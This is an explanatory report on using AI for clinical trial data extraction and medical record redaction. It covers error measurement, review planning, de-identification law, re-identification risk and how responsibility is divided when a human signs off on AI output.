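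The pass on the first task is less reassuring than it looks, because 2,441 of the 2,634 answers should have been "no metastasis". An AI that always gave that answer would have been 93% accurate. The published figures for the best model imply that it found about 144 of the 193 metastases, or 75%, while the human coders found about 91%. If a trial excluded patients whose cancer had spread, this model would miss the reason for exclusion far more often than its 97.6% accuracy suggests. Passweg and colleagues describe the five-point margin as a test of whether the models were worth developing further, not as a safety limit.

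The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small enough to run inside a hospital, so larger current models may make fewer errors. A trial still has to measure recall for each important field, because overall accuracy can be high even when recall is low.

### Combining AI and manual extraction

The Large & Unified Cancer Cohort (LUCC) initiative compared manual and AI extraction of 31 variables for 311 lung cancer patients from ten hospitals and clinics. Zarca reports in *From bottleneck to breakthrough* that the error rate was 14.2% for manual extraction, 7.0% for the AI alone and 4.4% for a combination in which staff reviewed only the 30% of cases the AI flagged as uncertain. The combination was about four times as fast as manual extraction.

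Review therefore removed about 37% of the AI's errors (2.6 of the 7.0 points). Reviewing a random 30% of cases would have removed at most about 30%, so the flags were better than chance. But if the reviewers caught 80% of the errors they saw, the flagged cases contained only about 46% of all the errors, and the rest were in cases where the AI was confident. Low confidence therefore shouldn't be the only reason to review a critical field.

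Zarca works for Lifen, a company that uses AI to extract data from hospital records, and doesn't explain how the researchers established the correct answers. The manual error rate is also about nine times that of Li and colleagues' research assistant, who read one report per patient. An AI can look better or worse than people depending on how hard the manual task is and who does it.

### Why agreement with manual data is not accuracy

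Many studies score an AI by how often it agrees with data that staff have already entered, but those data can contain errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) had a small language model read the German notes of 100 patients who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer and fill in up to 61 fields for each. For the first 90 patients, the model matched 83.6% of the data that nurses and doctors had entered in routine work. For the last ten, a medical physicist first checked the routine data and found that about 7.5% needed correcting. The model matched 83.8% of the corrected data.

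If 7.5% of the routine data for the first 90 patients were also wrong, the model's 83.6% agreement with those data would be consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 76.1% to 91.1%. Its accuracy was 91.1% (83.6 + 7.5) if it was right wherever the staff were wrong, and 76.1% (83.6 − 7.5) if it repeated all of their mistakes. Even a perfect model would have agreed with only 92.5% of the routine data.

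The date of the ECOG score, the measure of daily functioning that caused trouble in the prescreening trial, shows both kinds of misjudgement. For 24 patients, the staff had left the date of the first score blank and the model had supplied one, which counted as a mismatch in the agreement rate. When the researchers went back to the notes, they found a date for 23 of the 24. The model's date was right for 14 patients and wrong for ten. Counting all 24 as mismatches meant treating 14 correct dates as failures, but accepting them all would have added ten wrong dates to the database.

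Dates were among this model's worst fields, although they were the best in the ultrasound study. An ultrasound report contains few dates, whereas a clinic note may give dates for a diagnosis, several scans and earlier visits. The model can then pick the date of the wrong event, and a format check won't catch the error.

Passweg and colleagues used a more careful reference, in which two coders labelled each report and a senior oncologist settled disagreements. Two senior oncologists then reviewed the cases where the best model disagreed with this reference, without knowing which answer was the model's. They did not uphold the reference in 16 of 64 disagreements about metastases and 14 of 64 about treatment response. The best model had failed the test for treatment response, but it passed when compared with the corrected reference.

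That result is probably too favourable to the model, because the oncologists reviewed only the cases where the model and the reference disagreed, and so missed any mistakes the two shared. As with a registry audit, a trial that tests an AI should also recheck some of the cases where the two agree.

### How errors reach the trial's result

If an AI makes random errors, misreading some blood pressures as too high and others as too low, the average in each group hardly changes, but the values become more scattered. Suppose the true readings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 and the errors have one of 5. The variance (the standard deviation squared) rises from 225 to 225 + 25 = 250, so the trial needs about 11% more participants to detect the same effect.

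With yes-or-no outcomes, random errors also shrink the difference between the groups:

observed difference = true difference × (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose cancer progresses in 40% of the participants on standard treatment and 30% of those on a new drug. The AI finds 90% of the progressions and wrongly reports progression in 5% of the other participants. The trial will then record progression in 39% and 30.5% of participants, a difference of 8.5 percentage points instead of 10.

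Such errors can do harm even though they make the drug look less effective than it is. They also shrink differences in side effects, so a harmful drug looks safer. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, they make the two look more alike, which is what the sponsor hopes to find.

Systematic errors follow a pattern. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract data on 1,734 breast cancer patients. It was 90.8% accurate in a check of 900 entries, but it failed to combine the data from successive operations for 122 of the 260 patients who had more than one operation. If an AI missed second operations at that rate in a trial where 20% of one group and 10% of the other needed one, the trial would report about 10.6% and 5.3%, roughly halving the difference between the groups.

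Errors are most dangerous when they are more common in one group than in the other. Suppose the new drug has no effect, so cancer progresses in 40% of both groups. The AI finds 90% of the progressions on standard treatment but only 80% of those on the new drug, perhaps because doctors describe the scans differently. With a 5% false positive rate in both groups, the trial records progression in 39% of patients on standard treatment and 35% of those on the new drug, so the drug appears to lower the rate by four percentage points.

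A larger trial makes this worse. With 1,000 participants in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, so the statisticians would be cautious. With 10,000 in each group, that figure falls to about 1.3 points, so the false benefit would look like a firm finding.

An audit should therefore compare the AI's error rates between the treatment groups. A statistician independent of the trial's staff can do this without revealing which treatment each participant received. ICH E6(R3) also lets sponsors set up a committee to decide whether reported outcomes meet the trial's definition, and says its members should typically not know who received which treatment. An AI isn't blinded in this way if the notes it reads name the drug.

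### What clinicians need in order to check an entry

For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams at two American institutions. Together they built Libretto, a tool that extracts data from patients' notes, and the clinicians used it for 14 tasks. In 12 of these tasks, the clinicians struggled to make the model apply judgements they made themselves when reading a record.

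When checking, they most valued being able to jump from an entry to the highlighted passage in the note. They also needed to know whether the note was a good source for that fact. One clinician would take a date of diagnosis only from a pathology specimen or an operation, because doctors' notes were not always accurate. Another trusted the diagnostic section of a pathology report over the section on the patient's history.

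When notes conflicted, the clinicians wanted to see the competing values ranked by reliability. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so a single mistake can end up in five notes. The clinicians also wanted the tool to show uncertainty, for example when a note says only that something happened "six months ago". Some suggested confidence ratings, although Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues warn that these tend to be unreliable.

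Finally, the clinicians wanted to choose which patients to test the tool on. One asked for a patient whose cancer was at stage 2 at diagnosis and later reached stage 4, since a model could easily report the wrong stage. Libretto had no way to search for such patients. Checking a few patients at a time helped the clinicians improve their instructions, but it couldn't give them an error rate.

The researchers saw no invented facts in any of the projects. The typical problem was a true statement that didn't answer the question, such as a cancer stage from the wrong time. A reviewer who checks only that the highlighted passage supports the entry would miss this problem. The review screen should therefore show the exact question, including the date it refers to, next to the passage.

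### A review plan for one form

A hypothetical trial compares a new drug with standard treatment in 300 people with advanced lung cancer. The main outcome is how long participants live without the cancer progressing. Each participant has eight visits, and after each visit an AI fills in ten fields on a case report form, for a total of 2,400 forms and 24,000 entries.

| Field | Effect of an error on safety | Effect on the main result | Check |
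|---|---|---|---|
| Participant code | High | High | Automatic rule: software copies the code from the record it opened |
| Visit date | Low | Medium | Automatic rule: a real date within the planned period; 10% sample |
| Height | Low | None | Automatic rule: plausible and unchanged; 10% sample |
| Smoking history | Low | Low | 10% sample |
| Kidney test | High | Low | Direct transfer from the laboratory; a person checks unusual values; 10% sample |
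| ECOG score | Medium | Medium | Single review |
| Other medicines | Medium | Low | Single review |
| Dose of the trial drug | High | Medium | Automatic rule: a dose the trial allows; single review |
| Side effects | High | Low | Single review of the whole note; double review if serious |
| Progression of the cancer | Medium | High | Double review |

Not every critical field needs human review. A wrong participant code would assign all ten facts on the form to the wrong person, but software can copy the code more reliably than a person can check it.

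Height gets little attention because this trial gives everyone the same dose and doesn't use height in its main analysis. If the dose depended on body size, a wrong height could lead to a wrong dose, so height would need a single review before treatment.

The reviewer lists the side effects described in the note before seeing the AI's list, to notice any that the AI left out. A second person reads the note if either list contains a serious event, such as one that put the participant in hospital. This review can't wait for the next milestone, because the participant may need a lower dose now.

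For progression, two people read the scan report separately, without seeing the AI's answer or knowing the patient's treatment group, and a third person settles any disagreement. The AI doesn't reduce the amount of reading here, but its answer is still useful because a case where it disagrees with both readers deserves another look.

Suppose a simple entry takes 45 seconds to check, and side effects and progression take three minutes each. Reviewing all ten fields once would take 480 hours. If 5% of the forms contain a serious side effect, the plan would take about 468 hours, but it would shift reviewers' time from height and smoking history to the main result.

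This is a good exchange even though reviewers find fewer errors, because a wrong height changes nothing in this trial, while a few wrong progression entries could change its conclusion if they fall mostly in one group. If the AI gets 2% of entries wrong, there are 48 errors in height and 48 in progression. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would find 38 of the wrong heights in 30 hours, or one every 47 minutes. For progression, the first reviewer would leave about ten errors, and a second would find about eight of them in 120 hours, or one every 15 or 16 hours. The second reviewer would find even fewer if both tend to miss the same cases.

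The plan also needs triggers that send an entry in any field to a person. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which software first checks formats, ranges and missing fields. A person then reviews any case that fails these checks, has low confidence or looks unlike the documents the AI usually reads. The reviewer sees the source passage, and the system stores each correction with that passage so that staff can later see which errors recur.

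The staff should adjust the plan based on the sample results. If they find no errors in a 10% sample of heights, which is 240 entries, the true error rate is probably below 1.25%. If 12 of the 240 are wrong, they should look for a common cause, such as a clinic that records height in inches, and correct it once for all the forms. For dose and progression, the sponsor's monitor should also compare a sample of the reviewed entries with the source to see how many errors the hospital's reviewers miss.

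Before relying on this plan, the hospital should check every field in the first few hundred forms against the notes. It should switch a field to sampling only when the results for that field justify it.

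## Redacting medical records

Unlike an entry on a case report form, a redacted letter is hard to correct once the hospital has sent it. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand how carefully someone should read the letter, which depends largely on who will receive it.

### Redaction, de-identification and anonymisation

Redaction means masking or removing details in a record. De-identification is the wider task of making it hard to tell who the record describes. It can also involve replacing details, such as a date of birth with an age. A record is anonymised only if nobody could realistically identify the person.

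Suppose a letter gives the name and address of a 61-year-old woman who is a bishop and has Huntington's disease. If an AI masks the name and address, the hospital has redacted the letter without making the patient anonymous. There are so few women bishops of that age that a reader could probably work out who she is.

The main American law on health privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. Under the Safe Harbor method, they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, places smaller than a state and dates tied to the patient. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person assesses the data and documents that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) explains that organisations outside healthcare borrow the Safe Harbor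 list because the rules are simple to apply and the legal result is predictable.

The Safe Harbor list of identifiers to remove doesn't mention occupation, and it allows ages under 90, so software built around it may leave "61-year-old bishop" in a letter. Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Anyone who read the letter would see the problem, but if nobody reads it, the hospital may never find out.

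The EU's GDPR, which has no such list, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means that people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If no one could, the data are anonymous and fall outside the GDPR. A hospital that keeps the original letters can easily match them to the redacted ones, so the redacted letters normally remain personal data for that hospital. Anonymous data can also become personal data as tools for identifying people improve.

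Neither law sets a numerical limit on the risk. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a limit of 0.09, or roughly one chance in 11, from Ontario's privacy commissioner. The paper proposes simulating an attacker who shortlists the people a record might describe. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital redacts the record further or withholds it.

### Missed identifiers, lost meaning and invented text

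Missing an identifier exposes a patient, but redacting too much makes the record less useful. *RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Oracle's redaction system, gives the example of a patient who is 76 years old and takes 76 mg of aspirin a day. Masking every "76" would remove the dose along with the age.

Standard scores count all unnecessary masks equally. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, point out that masking a drug or a diagnosis does far more damage than masking "the". They also criticise an existing measure of lost clinical meaning, which is based on whether a record would still receive the same diagnosis codes. Masking a patient's job or family situation usually leaves the codes unchanged, although both can affect treatment.

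Language models can also change the text or add to it. Oxford researchers, whose benchmark appears below, gave records to Gemma 7B, a small model from 2024. The model invented an earlier injury and offered treatment advice. The researchers found no invented text in a sample of GPT-4's output.

A hospital can largely prevent invented text by not letting the model rewrite the letter. In the tool that Burkin (2026) describes in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, the model only lists identifiers. Ordinary software then masks each one it finds in the note and ignores the rest. If a hospital's AI does rewrite whole letters, software can compare each one with the original and hold back any with changes other than the masks. Reviewers then don't need to look for invented text.

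### The Oxford benchmark

Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested people and AI on 3,650 records from a group of Oxford hospitals. Clinicians marked the identifiers by hand, then compared and corrected their work to produce the reference labels. The records were mostly reports on scans and tissue samples, and about 3.6% of their words were identifiers. In the table, precision is the share of masked words that were identifiers.

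| Reader or tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, with ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| AnonCAT, redaction software adapted to the hospital | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-3.5, with ten examples | 80.7% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, with five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 8B had the highest recall, but it masked about 12 harmless words for every identifier, so its output would be of little use to researchers. Microsoft's service came closest to matching the clinician. Microsoft provided it free and helped fund the study, but Kuo and colleagues state that the company had no say in the design or analysis.

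These figures are weak evidence of how well the tools protect patients' names. Of the 6,901 names in the records, 6,870 belonged to healthcare staff and only 31 to patients or their relatives, too few for Kuo and colleagues to report a separate result. A hospital that plans to redact discharge letters, which may name the patient in every paragraph, needs to run its own test.

Results also varied by type of record. GPT-4 scored 0.949 on general tissue reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on X-ray reports about bones and joints, which contain many terms named after people. The score combines recall and precision, and 1 is perfect.

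### Results for 2026 models

All the language models in the Oxford benchmark date from 2024 or earlier. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested newer ones on 100 notes about children with cancer at a Texas hospital. The notes contained 5,322 marked identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of them with 88.3% precision, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 93.1% with about the same precision. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% but produced 2,264 false positives, more than three times as many as Sonnet. Two tools built for redaction found only 76% and 80%.

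The newer models are therefore not clearly better than Microsoft's service was in Oxford, although the notes are too different for a direct comparison. Overall recall also makes the models look better than they are, because 72% of the identifiers were dates, which are easy to spot. Even the best models found only 50% to 78% of unusual identifiers, such as internal codes.

Many of the misses were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a hospital building. Sonnet missed 61 of these. When Palacios and colleagues added four kinds of local identifier to its instructions, it found 48 of the 61, but it also masked more harmless text. They had based the new instructions on errors in the same notes, so the improvement on new notes might be smaller.

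Hospitals don't necessarily need the largest models. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) reports 99% recall and precision for small models given extra training on redaction. But a tool's results can change sharply between hospitals. Aghakasiri and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 with ClinicalBERT, a small medical model. On Canadian referral letters, Llama found 99% of the identifying words and ClinicalBERT 93%, and Llama was also far more precise. On discharge summaries from the American hospital whose notes ClinicalBERT was trained on, ClinicalBERT found 95% and Llama 94%, and ClinicalBERT was more precise.

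Combining different kinds of tools helps. In Burkin's development tests on American nursing notes, a language model alone found 95.6% of the identifiers, a smaller model trained on clinical notes found 87.0%, and the two together found 98.7%. If their misses had been unrelated, the combination would have missed about 0.6% instead of 1.3%, so their misses were somewhat correlated. Burkin built the tool himself, which is a reason for caution, but he fixed the plan for the final test in advance.

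The gain comes from masking whatever either tool flags, as British Columbia's registry does with its two models. Masking only what two detectors agree on is risky. In *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), requiring agreement cut the share of people's names found in a collection of company e-mails from 99.1% to 83.1%, and an attack that linked masked names to real people succeeded about five times as often.

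Asking a model to check its own findings can also introduce errors. When Burkin had the language model confirm each identifier it had listed, the model rejected about a quarter of the real ones.

### How many identifiers people miss

The Oxford clinicians' recall of 98.6% probably overestimates the share of identifiers that one reader finds. It was measured against the clinicians' own combined work, so an identifier that none of them noticed didn't count as a miss. Whenever two of them disagreed, it was because one had overlooked a word, and they always agreed once both had seen it. Their errors were lapses of attention, which a second reader has a good chance of catching.

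Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, who built an early redaction program, measured how many identifiers human readers find in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008). On nursing notes from intensive care, a single reader found 81% of the identifiers on average and a pair found 94%. If the two readers' misses were unrelated, a pair would find about 96%, so the second reader helped nearly as much as a fully independent one would. The notes were full of shorthand and harder to read than Oxford's reports, which may explain why single readers did so much worse on them.

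People have more trouble with details they don't think of as identifying. In the Texas study, the AI models masked 414 items that the three trained annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged them all to be real identifiers, mostly buildings, operating rooms and hospital abbreviations. Palacios and colleagues then marked the same terms wherever they occurred in ten of the notes, which raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. The annotators had therefore found at most 87% of the identifiers in those notes, although the researchers chose the ten notes where people and models disagreed most.

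### The risk per record

A recall of 99% sounds safe, but a record is safe only if the AI finds every identifier in it. If the AI and the reviewer together miss a share m of the identifiers, a record contains n of them, and the misses are independent, then

share of records with at least one visible identifier = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

where m = (1 − recall) × (1 − catch rate). With 99% recall, 20 identifiers per record and no reviewer, m is 1% and the share is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a reviewer catches 80% of the misses, m falls to 0.2% and the share to about 4%.

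| AI's recall | Records with a visible identifier, no review | Same, if a reviewer catches 80% of the misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 18% |
| 99% | 18% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 0.4% |

In a batch of 1,000 letters, an AI with 99% recall leaves 200 identifiers visible, spread over about 182 letters. After review, 40 remain, in about 39 letters.

In practice, misses are correlated, which can make the result better or worse. An AI that fails to recognise a surname may miss it every time it appears in a letter. Suppose the 20 identifiers are five different ones, each appearing four times, and the AI finds either all four mentions or none. Then only about 5% of letters contain a miss, but each of those letters reveals the same identifier four times.

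Review is less effective if the reviewer overlooks the same things as the AI. A reviewer might catch 80% of the identifiers that someone unmasked at random as a test, but only 30% of those the AI misses, because these are the obscure ones. About 13% of the records would then still contain an identifier after review, rather than the 4% expected from the test.

In the ten notes from Texas, Sonnet with its original instructions found 97.2% of the identifiers that the annotators had marked, but only 84.7% after the researchers added the 227 that the annotators had missed. These rates imply that Sonnet missed nearly all of the 227. If the same annotators had reviewed its output, they would probably have caught very few of these errors.

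Using several AIs instead of a person doesn't remove the problem, because they can all miss the same details. About a fifth of the misses in the Texas study were common to all four of the best models, mostly local terms and incomplete dates.

### Identifying patients from redacted notes

Even a letter with every listed identifier masked can reveal who the patient is. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital data from Washington State. The data contained no names or addresses but gave the hospital, the diagnosis and the doctor. The researcher compared the data with news reports and matched 35 of 81 patients named in the reports to their records.

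Such attacks used to take expertise and a lot of manual work, as *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) notes, and language models may reduce both. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They redacted the notes with a standard tool, then trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient, including sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance, from the remaining text. They then looked up everyone in the hospital's database who matched the guesses and picked one person at random.

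At best, this identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. An attacker who always guessed the most common answer for each fact would have succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a risk of 0.34% would mean about 170 identified patients in a widely shared collection of American intensive care and emergency records.

The test assumes that the attacker has the hospital's full list of patients, which few outsiders would. The redaction tool may also have left some identifiers in the notes, which would have made the guesses easier. But a real attacker might know something else about the patient, and so wouldn't have to choose at random from the matches.

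An average risk of 0.34% is far below Ontario's limit of 9%, but the risk varies widely between patients. It may be close to zero for a patient with high blood pressure and close to 100% for the bishop. A hospital should therefore look at its most unusual records instead of relying on the average.

More careful masking would not solve this. Jiang and colleagues measured how well a model could predict a patient's neighbourhood on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 82.8 with the original notes, 78.4 with the redacted ones and 58.6 with the diagnosis alone. Hospitals often can't remove the diagnosis, because the record would be useless to researchers without it. *Anonpsy* (2026) tests a method of rewriting psychiatric case histories. In one example it gives, psychiatrists still recognised the original patient, although they rated the risk to that patient as minimal.

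### Three kinds of release

The same redacted letters carry different risks depending on where they go. The table assumes an AI with 99% recall and letters with 20 identifiers each.

| Release | What the hospital can do about a missed identifier | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment: approved researchers read the letters on the hospital's system and can't copy them | Mask it for everyone at once | A random sample |
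| Partner under contract: another organisation receives a copy and promises not to identify anyone | Ask the partner to mask or delete it | One person reads every letter |
| Public: anyone can download the letters | Very little | Two people read every letter separately, and an expert assesses what remains |

In the secure environment, a missed surname reaches only a few people, who have agreed not to identify patients and can report it. Because the hospital can undo most of the harm, the error is less critical than in the earlier rating, which assumed researchers would keep copies. If a letter takes three minutes to read, checking 100 random letters takes five hours. A reader who catches 80% of the identifiers the AI missed should find about 16, enough to show what kinds it misses. Kuo and colleagues also recommend giving researchers only the data they need. Staff should check any text a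 researcher wants to take out of the environment, because removing it makes it one of the other two kinds of release.

A contract allows the hospital to sue or end the partnership, but the hospital still can't tell how many copies exist or who has read them. Reading 1,000 letters takes 50 hours, which costs £1,500 at an assumed £30 an hour. This review catches 160 of the 200 missed identifiers, at about £9 each. Many of these will be dates or building names that do little harm. If only one in ten is as revealing as a surname, the hospital pays about £94 for each of those, which is a reasonable price for keeping a patient's medical history private.

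These figures assume that the reviewer reads the whole letter, not just the masked passages. If the hospital has 100,000 letters, reading each one once would take 5,000 hours. Inviting the partner into the secure environment would then be better than sending out letters that nobody has read.

For a public release, a second reader is worth paying for even though they find fewer identifiers than the first. If they catch half of the 40 identifiers that the first reader missed, each one they catch costs £75, and each revealing one costs £750. About 2% of the letters would still contain an identifier, so the hospital should first ask whether a table of diagnoses and ages would do instead. The expert's task is to find patients like the bishop, whom a reader looking for names and dates might overlook.

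Large collections of medical notes that researchers call public are often not open to everyone. Kuo and colleagues describe the MIMIC collections as among the largest publicly available, and cite a recall of 94.3% for the method used to redact them. But according to Burkin, users of MIMIC's notes must have credentials and sign an agreement, so the collection is closer to a release under contract than a public one.

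How cautiously the AI masks text should also depend on how the records will be released. On nursing notes, Burkin's most cautious setting missed 10 of 889 identifiers with 54% precision, and a more selective setting missed 31 with 83% precision. The cautious setting makes roughly 27 more unnecessary masks for each additional identifier it finds. That is acceptable for a public release, especially as it still removes under 1% of the other text. In a secure environment, where other safeguards protect the patient, the selective setting may serve researchers better.

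### The case for full automation

Singh and colleagues describe RedactOR as fully automated. They argue that hospitals produce too much text for people to redact by hand, which is true when records are processed continuously. RedactOR looks for identifiers in short pieces of text, masks them and then searches again for any it missed. In a test on 100 notes, it had 95.3% recall and 97.7% precision. It did better than the single readers in the 2008 study, so it is fair to ask why a hospital should pay people to check its work.

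One reason for human review is that a reviewer can help even if they are worse than the AI at finding identifiers. A person who would find only 81% of the identifiers alone can still catch many of the ones RedactOR leaves, provided the two tend to miss different ones. A second reason is that the AI still leaves identifiers in some notes. On a measure that fails a note for a single miss, RedactOR scored only 79%. A commercial product from John Snow Labs scored 90%, which would still leave one note in ten with a visible identifier.

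Singh and colleagues advise users to protect the output as carefully as the original records. Oracle encrypts the redacted data and requires scientists and engineers to complete privacy training before they can see them. The case for full automation is strong in a secure environment like this. The paper contains no evidence that the same output would be safe to send to a partner or publish without review.

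RedactOR can also replace identifiers with realistic substitutes, so that every "Wilson" becomes "Chang". If the AI misses a real name, an outsider can't easily tell it from the invented ones, but neither can a reviewer, so the review has to come before the substitution.

RedactOR uses a list of fields for each type of record, with a rule for each field: leave it alone, mask it, replace it with a code, or send it to the language model. A person has to approve this list, because a wrong rule would expose the same field in every record. The Texas hospital's list of local terms also applies to every note the AI reads. *Can AI models rival humans in anonymising patient data?* (NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, 2025) quotes one of the Oxford researchers as saying that human judgement must remain at the centre of such systems. In a secure environment, spending a few hours checking these lists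 and a sample of the output will probably protect more patients than spending the same time reading letters one by one.

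## Who is responsible when a human has signed off

Before a hospital sends out a redacted letter, the clerk who read it may have to sign to confirm that it is ready. If a researcher then finds a patient's surname in the letter, the clerk, the clerk's manager, the hospital and the company that made the AI may each say that somebody else was responsible. They could all be partly right, because "responsible" can refer to four things:

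- The duty to do a task. The clerk had to read the letter.
- Accountability, the duty to explain and answer for the outcome. The hospital has to explain what happened, even if it did nothing illegal.
- Blame, the moral criticism that somebody deserves. Much of it might fall on the manager, who allowed one minute for each letter.
- Liability, the legal responsibility to compensate for harm or bear a sanction. The hospital may have to pay the patient.

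A signature shows who had the task. The other three may fall on people who never saw the letter.

### Knowledge and control

Aristotle excused people for what they did under compulsion or through ignorance. Philosophers still usually set two similar conditions for blame: the person knew, or ought to have known, what they were doing, and they could have acted differently. The words "ought to have known" matter because people can choose to stay ignorant, as a clerk does by signing letters without checking what they say.

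Suppose the clerk has one minute to check a letter that takes three minutes to read, so they can read only a third of it. If a surname that the AI missed could be anywhere in the letter, and the clerk notices 80% of the surnames they read, they have about a 27% chance of catching it. They sign 480 letters in an eight-hour day. If 2% of these, or about ten, contain a visible surname, the clerk catches two or three and passes about seven. They know that some of the letters they sign are wrong, but not which ones. If they read every letter in full, they would finish only 160 a day.

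The clerk therefore deserves little blame for missing a mistake in any particular surname. The manager deserves more, because they could have found out how long a letter takes to read and changed the target. But the clerk is still to blame for what they control, such as spending the minute on their phone or signing a statement that they read the whole letter when they didn't. They should also tell someone that a minute isn't enough, although this is easier for a senior doctor than for a temporary clerk who could lose the job.

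One minute is sometimes enough to review a report. British Columbia's experts had at most a minute per report in the registry's audit, and a registrar who spends that long on a report that plainly describes breast cancer, then rejects it, had what they needed to get it right.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which effective oversight depends on the reviewer having knowledge, time, authority and a practical way to intervene. Blame depends on much the same conditions, so a reviewer who lacks time and authority deserves less blame for the errors that get through.

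Sometimes nobody meets both conditions. A laboratory might change the layout of its reports in a way that causes the AI to misread them, although nobody could reasonably have expected this. Nobody deserves blame for the first errors, but somebody still has to explain them, and the law may require somebody to pay.

### Should the signer answer for everything?

The simplest position is that whoever signs is responsible. KevinMD's *AI governance in health care* (2026), an opinion piece by someone who has built and deployed clinical AI, holds that responsibility, liability and professional duty never transfer to software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* likewise leaves final responsibility with qualified professionals.

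There are good reasons for this view. Software can't apologise to a patient, lose its licence or pay compensation. A named signer gives the patient somebody to ask. If signers could excuse themselves by saying they had followed the AI, their signatures would mean little, and they would have less reason to check its output carefully.

Even if software can't be responsible, the signer isn't necessarily responsible, because other people designed the software, bought it and decided how staff would use it. The threat of blame makes people more careful only if they are able to take more care. It won't help the clerk who has one minute to read a letter that takes three. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that giving physicians the final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works, and points to growing evidence that they are ill-prepared for it.

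### Dividing responsibility by control

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) propose in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* that accountability be "in proportion to operational control". Physicians would answer for their judgement in each case. Hospitals would answer for testing the AI on local patients, fitting it into the work and monitoring its performance. Developers would answer for design, updates and the handling of known limitations.

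One example is an AI that drafts replies to patients' messages. Some drafts are too reassuring or conflict with the local rules on which symptoms are urgent. A doctor may correct the drafts they see, but the organisation is better placed to notice the same fault recurring across thousands of messages.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides responsibility similarly, because doctors who use an AI often can't inspect its training data, change its updates or detect on their own that the data it receives have changed. It also cites a survey in which 92.3% of patients considered a specialist's oversight necessary. Patients can reasonably want a doctor to check the AI without wanting that doctor blamed for its design.

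"In proportion" suggests shares that add up to 100%, but control often overlaps. If the developer could have prevented the error by fixing the fault, the hospital by allowing more time, and the reviewer by reading the last paragraph, the failure of the other two doesn't reduce the blame each deserves. Shares make more sense for compensation, where several parties have to divide one bill. Pan and colleagues propose their rule but haven't tested it.

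A reviewer's control is better measured by what they could reasonably have done with the time, information and authority they had than by how involved they were. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) says that people bear a greater share of responsibility the more they are involved. Taken literally, this would reward reviewers for looking at less by reducing their responsibility.

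### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the person nearest to the failure may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash and absorb the force to protect the people inside. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, people paid more attention to the operators' mistakes than to the systems they were trying to control.

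The person in the crumple zone may be partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a video on her phone. American crash investigators gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that seldom needed her to intervene, without making sure that she watched it.

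Giorgetti and colleagues describe how a clinic could create the same situation. The clinic buys an AI that outperforms people, for example at detecting sepsis early, and has physicians approve its results. Because approving takes less time than examining a patient, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. The physicians soon have too little time to do anything except agree, but they are still formally in charge of every decision.

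A person who signs off on an AI's output can become what Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge". A court can divide compensation between several parties, but Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the physician's share may be too large for their part in the decision. The AI's designers and the hospital that planned the work would then pay too little.

Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it shows that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. Blame could also fall the other way. If hospital managers always blamed "the system", a reviewer who never opened the source documents might escape deserved criticism.

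### The BMJ's argument against "clinician in the loop"

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in The BMJ, applies a similar criticism to medical AI. It argues that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors, and isn't a failsafe patients can rely on. The arrangement assumes that doctors who are already short of time and attention can both care for patients and reliably catch the errors of a system they can't see inside.

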